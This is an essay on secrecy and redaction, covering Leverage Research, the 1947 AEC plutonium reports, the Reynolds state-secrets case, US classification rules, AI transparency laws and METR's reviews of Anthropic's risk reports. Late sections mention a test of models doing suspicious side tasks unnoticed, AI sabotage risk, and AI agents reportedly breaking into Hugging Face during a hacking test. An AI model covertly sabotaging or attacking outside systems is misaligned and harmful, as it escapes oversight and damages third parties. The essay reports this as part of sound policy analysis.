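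A critic who had known several of the founders read the available material and found nothing to support the claims. He thought the group had most likely made no discoveries on that scale. On his account, the group had stopped seeking outside criticism, could no longer tell whether its work was new or useful, and had put years of effort into research that was neither. A harsher commenter in another discussion called the group's secrecy an excuse to obstruct oversight and avoid peer review.

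Leverage's communications officer had explained the silence in an earlier post, which the critic drew on. She wrote that some of the research had seemed dangerous to share, but that often the group had simply preferred doing research to writing it up. She accepted that the group had communicated badly and that staff had sometimes become defensive when outsiders asked questions. Another employee, who joined after the break-up, pointed out that peer review arrived late in the history of science. This employee was inclined to think the group had broken some scientific norms by not making its findings accessible, but still considered the work early-stage science.

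The critic showed Leverage his post before publishing it. He corrected some errors, but Leverage still disagreed with his conclusion. He and the founder then bet $100 on whether any Leverage paper based mainly on the older research will have 100 citations from outsiders by October 2032.

Leverage said danger was a minor reason for its silence, and this dispute over its research does not show that anyone claimed danger to hide misconduct. But outsiders could not tell whether the group was withholding breakthroughs or had made none. They may have to wait until 2032 to find out, and even then a citation count will be only a rough guide.

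### The plutonium reports of 1947

Government archives offer better evidence, because officials sometimes write down why they want to keep something secret. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over the American nuclear programme from the wartime Manhattan Project. It inherited reports by doctors who had injected patients with plutonium and measured how their bodies distributed and excreted it. In 1994 President Bill Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate such research. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of ACHRE's final report, uses the agency's own papers to explain why the public never saw the doctors' reports.

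In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He thought it revealed nothing that the declassification rules protected. Two months later, an AEC declassification officer disagreed and wrote that the report appeared to be "the most dangerous" of the documents under review, because it could expose the experimenters, their employers and the government to a "devastating lawsuit". The officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without the patients' consent, but the report contained no record of consent. The officer also expected the public to react badly to how coldly the doctors had tabulated their results, including autopsy findings in two cases.

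In March the head of the AEC's Medical Division sided with the public relations staff against releasing the report, mainly for medico-legal reasons. On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. made the decision a general rule. In a memorandum transcribed in full in a blog post, *U.S. AEC document* (2012), he told the agency's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to classify as "secret", and not release, any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff also had to raise three reports from "restricted" to "secret" and check whether any copies had reached outsiders, such as the Department of Commerce.

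Haywood sorted documents by how the public would feel about them. He exempted those about using radioactive materials to treat disease, though a medical paper can also contain technical information about the materials. An official worried about enemies learning nuclear secrets would have had to check those papers too.

According to a memo that ACHRE found, staff had extended the instruction by May to routine health checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures. A colonel had said that only experiments in which someone deliberately put material into a person's body needed to be secret.

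In letters that April and November, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set two conditions for future experiments. Doctors had to expect some benefit to the patient, and they had to document the patient's consent. These rules were sensible, but the agency also used them to decide which of the older, secret experiments it could make public. As a result, the worse the doctors had behaved in an experiment, the more reason the agency had to hide it. Doctors had given 17 plutonium injections before the letters, and all of them broke both conditions, so the reports had to stay secret.

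In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, questioned the decision, asking whether the AEC could release the report on the two patients and another on a third. The laboratory's directors of biology and health believed that releasing them would not be "prejudicial to the national interests". The AEC refused, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. A fuller report of 1950 became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

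ACHRE found that the AEC publicly said it wanted secrecy in science only for national security, while it withheld information about experiments to protect its image and avoid legal claims. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) reported that officials had kept up this story for decades. *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* (The Harvard Crimson) describes a committee meeting where staff released a 1950 letter denying the experiments. A speaker named Moreno suggested that the letter's writer was either misinformed or "simply covering up", but added that nobody now knows who knew what.

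The officials may have been more sincere than their memos suggest. In a footnote, ACHRE acknowledges that some of them may have thought bad publicity could itself endanger national security, presumably because the nuclear programme depended on public support. This is the scandal-as-hazard argument again, and the officials had the same conflict of interest as the laboratory's director. They were protecting their own agency from lawsuits, since patients and their families couldn't sue over injections that the agency had helped to hide from them.

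### The accident report that no judge read

On 6 October 1948 an engine of a B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, and nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian observers. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force refused to hand over the report, and its senior lawyer swore that doing so would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge offered to read the report and decide which parts, if any, were secret. The government would not show it to him, so he treated the government's negligence as proven and awarded the widows damages. An appeals court agreed.

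The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. In *U.S. v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Vinson (1953) acknowledged that judges must not surrender control over evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". But he thought that too much inquiry could reveal the very secret the government was trying to protect. Under his compromise, a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in his office, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The plane had been testing secret equipment, so there was a reasonable danger that the report mentioned it.

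The test depends on the kind of flight. An accident report from a secret mission would pass whether it contained forty pages of circuit diagrams or forty pages about bad maintenance and one passing reference to the equipment, and only someone who read the report could tell which it contained.

Vinson also thought that the widows could manage without the report, because nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash and the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members. This is a fair point, but people who were in the air can't necessarily say what went wrong on the ground. The widows settled for a total of $170,000, according to ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

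The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and a relative of one of the dead men found it in 2000. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists' access to information, says that the report mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details, and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident. The group also says that the secret project had nothing to do with the crash, and that the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had all made errors. If so, the crew's testimony might well have been incomplete.

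The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of lying. Louis Fisher's *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, a statement calling for new legislation, also argued that the government had misled the judges in the case that established the privilege. The government denied any fraud and asked the court to dismiss the case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). The Air Force may have been sincere when it refused to hand over the report. An enemy can learn something from routine details about a bomber, and people who read the report fifty years later knew which details had turned out not to matter.

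In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the families' claim that the government had committed a fraud upon the court by invoking the privilege. According to FindLaw's summary of *Herring v. US* (2005), the claim failed because the families had not shown that the government committed perjury. It is hard to prove that someone lied in an affidavit half a century earlier, and their failure to do so doesn't mean that the report contained an important secret. On the published evidence, the report seems to have contained very little about the equipment and a good deal about negligence.

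The trial judge could probably have settled the matter in an afternoon by reading the report in his office. Only one more person would have known its contents, and the widows and the public would have had some assurance that there was a real secret. An organisation that can trust a contractor with part of a pathogen method can probably trust one independent reader with an accident report.

### What American officials may not classify

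The United States now has explicit rules against what the AEC did. The general one is in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama issued to govern national security secrets. Under section 1.7, officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency
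- restrain competition
- prevent or delay the release of information that national security does not require them to protect.

President Ronald Reagan's 1982 order had already stated the ban in the same words, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

The 2009 order also makes it harder to classify something without a reason. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must put a concise reason on the document with his name or identifier. If there is significant doubt about whether the information needs to be classified, he must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is only about the level, he must choose the lower one. He must also set a date or event that will end the secrecy, and no information may stay classified indefinitely.

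Information about nuclear weapons comes under separate regulations. "Restricted Data" is a legal category for nuclear secrets, and "Formerly Restricted Data" covers the military use of atomic weapons. *Classification prohibitions*, one version of the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 1045.13), has essentially the same four bans and adds two more. Officials may not restrict a document unduly by classifying it at too high a level, or classify information to withhold facts that bear "solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety".

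That last rule would have helped in 1947. The plutonium reports were largely about what the metal does inside the human body, which people who worked with it had good reason to want to know. But the word "solely" lets an official argue that a health report is no longer solely about health if one sentence reveals how much plutonium a factory produces. That sentence isn't about health, but the official could remove it and release the rest.

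### How to challenge a label

Under section 1.8 of the 2009 order, people with authorised access who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Every agency must have a procedure for these challenges, protect challengers from retribution, offer them a review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them that they can appeal outside the agency.

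Appeals go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The Congressional Research Service lists its members as senior representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. Most of these bodies keep secrets themselves, so the panel may sympathise with an agency that wants to keep one. But its members do not all work for the agency whose reputation is at stake, so it is more independent than anyone Young could have turned to in 1947.

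Only people who already have authorised access to the information can use the challenge procedure, so the widows of the B-29 observers could not have used it. Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and appeal to the same panel if the agency refuses, but they first need to suspect that the document exists, and the plutonium patients had no reason to suspect that.

It is hard to measure how well the procedure works. If an agency receives few challenges, its labels may be accurate, or its staff may be afraid to complain. The share of challenges that succeed is also hard to interpret, because staff may dare to challenge only the most obvious mistakes.

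The Congressional Research Service put the cost of the US classification system at $8.8 billion in the 2009 financial year, excluding the main intelligence agencies. About half of one per cent of that, $44.7 million, was spent on declassifying information. There was also a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records that were at least 25 years old. These figures are old now, and they don't show how many of those pages should have been classified. But an official who wrongly classified a document could be fairly confident that nobody would look at it again for decades.

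In 2010, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to assess whether staff were following classification rules. In the earlier calculation, such inspections raise *a*, the chance that someone independent reads a document with a false label.

### How well a written ban works

In 1951, President Harry Truman issued an order limiting classification to matters of national security. The AEC's history is therefore a rough test of whether a written ban is enough to stop officials from keeping secrets for the sake of public relations.

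ACHRE's chapter on secrecy concludes that officials continued to withhold information for fear of bad publicity after 1951. In the early 1950s, they were worried about public relations when they decided to keep quiet about collecting human tissue to measure fallout from bomb tests. The committee found a national security reason harder to identify in documents from the time than evidence of this worry, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

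Some officials tried to keep information from the public without classifying it. ACHRE quotes a 1951 letter in which the Air Force's surgeon general passed on conclusions about the effects of whole-body radiation and noted that the information was not classified but "should not be given general publicity". The order covered only formal classification, so it did not forbid such a request. People outside the government would have found it hard to obtain the information anyway, since the Freedom of Information Act did not exist until 1966.

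ACHRE found very few cases after about 1950 in which officials classified the existence of radiation research on human subjects. In 1955 the chairman of an advisory committee wrote that less than 5% of the AEC's medical programme was classified. Truman's order may have contributed to this change but can't fully explain it, because the change began before he signed it.

Haywood could state his motive openly in 1947. An official who did so today would be admitting that he had breached the order, so he would probably give a different reason or write nothing down. It is therefore hard to tell from later records whether the abuse became rarer or was only better hidden.

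The ban's wording also makes it hard to enforce, because officials break it only if they classify information "in order to" prevent embarrassment. If a document is both embarrassing and slightly sensitive, an official can say he was thinking only of the sensitive part. The Air Force could have said this about the crash report, perhaps truthfully. A rule about a document's contents is easier to enforce. The ban on withholding facts solely about health and safety is close to such a rule, because a reviewer can mostly apply it by reading the document.

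The laboratory could similarly ban using the hazard label for information that is only about how its staff behaved. The investigator's conclusions about the director would then be exempt from secrecy, whatever the director says about his motives. The laboratory should also require anyone who applies the label to write down who could do what harm with the information, in enough detail for an outside expert to check. Each year, the expert could read a random sample of labelled documents and any that staff dispute.

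Millidge is sceptical of having a trusted group review secret ideas. He expects the reviewers to be overwhelmed with requests, and he doesn't think that a small group of established people will produce most of a field's important insights. His second objection is about how science progresses and has little bearing on whether a reviewer can spot a misconduct report mislabelled as an information hazard. The first is more of a problem for a large organisation, although random checks reduce the work. If the penalty for a false claim is three times the gain, checking a little over a quarter of the labelled documents makes false claims unprofitable on average.

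A written ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment is worth having, mainly because an honest subordinate can cite it and an investigator can judge people by it. In 1947 Young had the support of two laboratory directors, but no rule prohibited the AEC's reason for refusing her. Under the 2009 order, that reason would have been plainly improper and she could have appealed. But a ban is weak protection when only the people it restrains can read the documents.

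### Does secrecy make institutions worse?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote about the status that secrets confer, argued in "The Weapon of Openness" that secrecy corrupts the institutions that rely on it, though he accepted that it can bring benefits for a while. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded because it was short and the country was at war, and an institution that had worked in secret for decades could not have repeated its success.

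In a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Bradshaw found the essay's argument plausible. He had the impression that secret organisations hide plenty of inefficiency and waste, and he expected there to be more than outsiders can see, since staff have every reason to conceal it. All else being equal, he expected a secret organisation to reason less well than an open one and be more prone to corruption. But he conceded that Kantrowitz offered little evidence, and that the essay should not change the mind of someone with a considered view in favour of secrecy.

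Gregory Lewis, lead author on the paper about information hazards in biotechnology, was not persuaded. He agreed that secrecy has these drawbacks, but asked whether they get steadily worse. If they do, they will eventually outweigh any benefit of secrecy. If they stay about the same, an organisation can reasonably accept them for as long as the benefits are larger.

Suppose, in invented units, that secrecy brings an agency 10 units of benefit a year and does it 2 units of harm. If the harm never changes, the agency gains 8 units every year and should carry on. If the harm grows by 1 unit each year, the gain disappears after eight years and secrecy does net harm from then on. The two cases look identical at the start, so the agency can't tell from its early successes which one it is in.

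Lewis thought the history of secret organisations did not show that secrecy harms them more over time. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency and most defence contractors have done secret work for decades, and from a quick look at the 1950s and the 1980s he did not get the impression that they had become dramatically worse. He admitted that the causes are hard to separate, because larger budgets may have made up for growing damage, or the agencies might have done even better if they had been more open. He thought people who claim a steady decline should have to demonstrate it.

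He also mentioned some successes of secrecy. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes, years before academics published it. The physicist Leo Szilard urged early nuclear scientists to be careful about what they published, and their caution may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead over its rivals. Openness has also backfired. According to Lewis, al-Qaeda began to explore biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

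Bradshaw replied that Kantrowitz would dismiss the Manhattan Project as a wartime exception, and that the real test would be large successes by institutions with a long history of secrecy. The NSA's discovery partly meets that test, though it is a single example, and Lewis himself warned that a few favourable cases prove little. The two men ended up agreeing that the main uncertainty was whether secrecy does a fixed amount of harm or causes inexorable decay.

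There is some evidence from the nuclear agencies that secrecy can do harm that takes decades to appear. The US Department of Energy inherited much of the AEC's work. In *Responsible Openness*, SEAB, which advises the Secretary of Energy, concluded that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of the department and undermined its ability to do its job. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the radiation committee's judgement that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation.

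This is evidence of lost trust, which is different from the decline in competence that Lewis was asking about. An agency can be good at building reactors and still lose the trust of the people who live near them. It also isn't clear how much of the distrust came from secrecy about weapons and how much from secrecy about patients, although people probably forgive a government more readily for hiding a bomb design than for hiding information about patients.

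Lewis's examples suggest that organisations can keep dangerous technical information secret for a long time without collapsing. They don't justify hiding misconduct, since none of the successes he lists depended on doing so. The laboratory is also in a better position than an agency that does everything in secret. If it withholds one protocol and publishes the rest of its work, outsiders can still see most of what it does and tell it when it is going wrong.

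## Documents that mix danger, trade secrets and embarrassing facts

So far, each of the laboratory's documents has held mostly one kind of secret, but many real documents hold several. An incident report may describe a weakness that a thief could still exploit and also name the manager who had known about it for months. Locking up the whole report protects the manager as well as the pathogen store, while publishing all of it reveals the weakness to potential thieves.

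A single fact can also belong to two kinds at once. A company that discovers a much faster way to train AI models has a trade secret, since its rivals would pay for the method. The method may also be a catastrophic information hazard, if faster training would produce dangerous systems before anyone can control them. The company can't separate the two by splitting the document, because the same paragraph is both valuable and dangerous.

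### Dividing a document by passage

American officials already do part of this work. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, which forbids secrecy for the sake of avoiding embarrassment, also requires them to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. An organisation can adapt the idea for its own documents:

1. Divide the document into passages small enough to hold one kind of information each. Often this means a sentence or a single figure.
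2. Write down one reason for each removal, which must be danger to others, a business confidence or somebody's privacy.
3. Publish everything else, and mark the places where something is missing.
4. Ask an independent reader to compare the full version with the published one and say in public whether the reasons are accurate.
5. Set a date for reviewing each removal.

The four questions for sorting information apply to each passage separately. The person who divides the document should not be someone it criticises.

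The company should give only one reason for withholding a passage, because a person with two reasons can switch between them. If an outside expert doubts that the passage is dangerous, a manager can say it is commercially sensitive, and once a patent removes that reason, he can cite the danger again. For a fact like the faster training method, both reasons may be true. The company should then ask whether it would still withhold the method if it no longer cared about money. If it would, and an independent expert agrees, the reason is danger and the stricter rules apply, so the owner can't publish the method merely because it has stopped being profitable. If it wouldn't, the company should label the method a business confidence.

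### A one-page incident report

Suppose somebody at the laboratory finds the pathogen store open one morning. An outside investigator writes a one-page report with six passages. The table shows a first attempt at dividing the report.

| What the full report contains | What the public reads | Reason for removal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 3 March a technician found the pathogen store open. Nothing was missing and nobody fell ill. | The same | None | None |
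| The model of the lock, and the fault that makes it open. At least four other laboratories use the same model. | "The lock had a fault. We have replaced it and told the maker." | Danger: a thief could use the fault elsewhere | 1 June |
| Maintenance staff reported the fault in November. The director refused to spend £4,000 on a new lock. | The same | None | None |
| The store held a modified virus. The report lists the three modifications. | "The store held a modified virus that can infect people." | Danger: the list would help someone recreate the virus | Every year, with no automatic release |
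| Staff were working overnight on a batch of enzyme, which takes nine hours at 41 degrees. | "Staff were working overnight on a batch of enzyme." | Business confidence | In two years |
| The technician's name, and the fact that she has since seen a doctor about anxiety. | "She had joined that year, and she reported the open door at once." | Privacy | Only if she asks |

The director will most want to remove the passage about the £4,000. He may argue that it reveals a weakness in the laboratory's security. But the public version already admits that the lock had a fault, and knowing the price of a new one would not help a thief. Once the laboratory has replaced the lock, none of the permitted reasons for removing text covers the director's refusal to pay.

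The fault is a harder case, because the other four laboratories urgently need to know about it. The laboratory can tell them and the maker in confidence. If the maker has done nothing by 1 June, the reviewer has to decide whether secrecy still protects those laboratories or just saves the maker from recalling a bad product. She may extend the secrecy, but she should announce the extension and give a new date.

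In the enzyme passage, the temperature is trivial, but the nine-hour shift may matter if the investigator thinks that tired staff failed to check the door. In that case the laboratory should remove only the temperature and publish the length of the shift, even though a rival might learn something from it. Explaining to people why a pathogen store stood open matters more than protecting the laboratory's income.

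This first attempt also contains a mistake that nobody would find by checking one passage at a time. Suppose that the laboratory has 40 staff. Half are technicians, a fifth of the technicians work nights, and a quarter of those joined this year. The public version gives away all three facts about the woman who found the door:

40 × ½ × ⅕ × ¼ = 1

Anyone who knows the laboratory can now work out who she is, although her name is gone. The laboratory should change "a technician" to "a member of staff" and leave out when she joined. After dividing a document, someone has to read the public version from start to finish, as a curious colleague or a patient thief would. (They should also delete the hidden words from the file, since a black rectangle in a digital document may cover text that anyone can copy.)

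The independent reader needs the full report so that she can say whether the removed passages would lead a member of the public to a different conclusion about what went wrong. She also needs to talk to staff, because comparing the two versions would not reveal the November warning if the director had persuaded the investigator never to mention it.

### What the law asks of AI developers

Developers of the most powerful AI models have to publish some of their safety documents, and the laws that require this also limit what they may remove. Under California's SB 53, large developers publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security as permitted grounds for redacting it, and the statute also allows redactions for public safety and to comply with other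 laws. A developer must describe the character and justification of a redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, and the two laws' redaction rules are almost the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the permitted grounds for redaction as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with law. The developer must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them "where possible", and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's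 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that these rules cover the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one.

The 2025 text, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces, also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of grounds for redaction under the amended Act does not include privacy as a separate ground. A developer who wanted to hide the technician's name would have to rely on another law that protects her, or leave her name out when writing the document.

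The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the chapter on safety and security as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those providers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary for assessing or reducing risks. They may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the clause on publication doesn't require them to explain each removal to the public. But the EU's AI Office sees the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires some, so in Europe a regulator can act as the independent reader.

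None of these rules lists embarrassment as a ground for redaction. A developer who wants to hide an embarrassing passage has to claim another ground, such as trade secrets or public safety. In the two American states, the duty to explain redactions is meant to discourage this. That duty is weakest where the public most needs an explanation, because a developer can say that justifying a redaction would reveal what it redacted. Keeping the unredacted original for five years helps an investigator who already suspects something, but someone still has to ask for it.

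New York treats incident reports differently from the documents that developers publish. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to a new state office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed.

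The exemption probably makes developers more candid, and it keeps thieves from learning about exploitable weaknesses. But it also covers the harmless parts of a report. If the laboratory's page about the open door were such a report, the office would learn that the director had refused to pay for a lock, while the public might see only a total that counted the incident without naming the laboratory. The law lets a developer publish a divided version too, but one with an embarrassing passage to hide has little reason to do so.

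### Five redactions in a risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let staff from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read what it removed from some of its safety documents. METR, based in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI system acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe (METR, 2025). METR saw the report with and without its redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

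METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a second round in more detail. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report and marked each with a footnote. METR asked what the redactions covered in general, whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them, and whether each one reasonably balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. It also asked whether the hidden text mattered to any of its disagreements with the report.

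The reason given in four footnotes was "intellectual property protection". METR thought this was broadly right, but found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. A firm might reasonably withhold that passage under a different label, as it might the bid costings that failed to qualify as a trade secret in Ontario. The fifth footnote read "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

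These corrections are small and led to no accusation of bad faith, but they matter because the public sees only the label. "Public safety" suggests that publishing the passage would endanger people outside the company, while "operational security" suggests that the company is protecting its own defences. Withholding a passage can serve both purposes, but a reader who sees only the first label will think the company's own interest played no part.

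METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, so that passage probably needed dividing again. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it found several of the supporting arguments weak, and it could explain why in public.

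### What the black bars leave out

A footnote cannot mark information that was never written into the document. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of its answers contained information that was not in the risk report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each item.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report includes some embarrassing facts. The risk report cited a test called SHADE-Arena, which measures how well a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments. Anthropic also said that a scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of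 the model's training environments, and that its staff had then briefly checked those environments by hand.

Neither fact would help anyone cause a catastrophe, and neither looks like much of a trade secret. They are minor embarrassments, common to any research group, and Anthropic volunteered them to its reviewer. But a member of the public who studied all five footnotes in the risk report would not have guessed either one.

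A summary can also hide things. The risk report said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the company could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after someone followed up. The original answers were not secret, because Anthropic had published them in another document. But METR thought the report somewhat overstated the result and worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five.

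Anthropic could also redact METR's review and, because the two organisations were still trying out the arrangement, veto its publication. METR could say whether anything had been redacted. It reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing details. Anthropic let METR tell people from the start that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have known to ask why if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted companies in future to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

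Anthropic shared a draft of the report with METR on 11 February, received METR's criticisms on 25 February and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones in response. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the earlier one, because it assessed the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later review, readers would have seen a better report with fewer criticisms, and would not have known how many of the improvements came from outside Anthropic.

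A report with no redactions may still leave a great deal out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns another Anthropic report of February 2026, had no specific redactions to assess. Here too, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence it shared only in private.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside review to four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where METR says otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and it helps readers judge whether they can rely on the published text. Companies could redact material but had no right to approve the report, and they could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement. Because a company with something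 to hide might have preferred to leave, the statement offers assurance only about the companies that stayed.

### When the missing passages are the evidence

The arrangement faced a harder test in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had studied the question from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

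According to METR, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic received a full report of about 100 pages and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. The conclusion depended on the redacted passages this time, whereas the redactions in March had hardly mattered.

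Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be "commercially sensitive" and would also risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right trade-off.

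This is a real example of the faster training method described earlier. McCandlish's argument about danger is plausible. If AI is already helping to build better AI, and nobody is sure how to control the result, publishing which techniques work best could well bring the danger closer. But Anthropic would have kept these techniques from its rivals even if they were perfectly safe, so an outsider's opinion of the danger would count for more than McCandlish's.

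It would help to know which reason applies to each removed passage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi's commentary on the report, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The data included measurements of algorithmic efficiency and of how well the company used its computers, along with headcount, lines of code and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. A detailed account of what made the algorithms more efficient might show a rival how to make the same gains. It is harder to see what a rival could build from a count of lines of code, though the count might reveal something about Anthropic's business. If Anthropic labelled each removed passage as commercially sensitive or dangerous, and METR said whether it agreed, readers could tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld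 for safety.

METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without giving away what it had to hide. The German translation of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of important evidence that lists what METR could and could not discuss. METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says that the table and other explanations in the text cover all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

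Anthropic also did not use its redaction power to remove the most awkward conclusions. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR still reported that Anthropic was speeding up, and judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If Anthropic had been redacting mainly to avoid embarrassment, it would have removed those sentences first. It may have been unable to, because METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had agreed to that rule beforehand.

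Readers could check a little of the argument. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmark results had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders can compare the two figures but can't measure the unreleased models.

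They are less able to judge what might slow progress down. METR saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the hidden evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

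An independent reader can vouch much more easily for a plain fact, such as whether a passage contains intellectual property, than for a judgement on which informed people differ. A second team might read the same hundred pages and arrive at a different figure, such as 1.4. The obvious remedy is to let a second team read them in confidence. Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and proposed that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A technical reader with no stake in the answer might be more useful than a committee of politicians, although Anthropic can't refuse Congress access.

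McCandlish said Anthropic would continue to assess the pros and cons of its redactions. A fixed review date would be a stronger commitment. Techniques that rivals don't have in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and by then Anthropic could probably publish some of the evidence without speeding anyone up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When an incident has a victim outside the organisation, the organisation no longer controls when it is disclosed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research all published reports on 26 August.

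An organisation that reports such an attack can publish how many agents took part, what their goal seemed to be and how long it took to notice them. Those facts may be highly embarrassing, but nobody could use them to break into anything. The organisation should send details of the weaknesses that the agents exploited only to the people who have to repair the systems.

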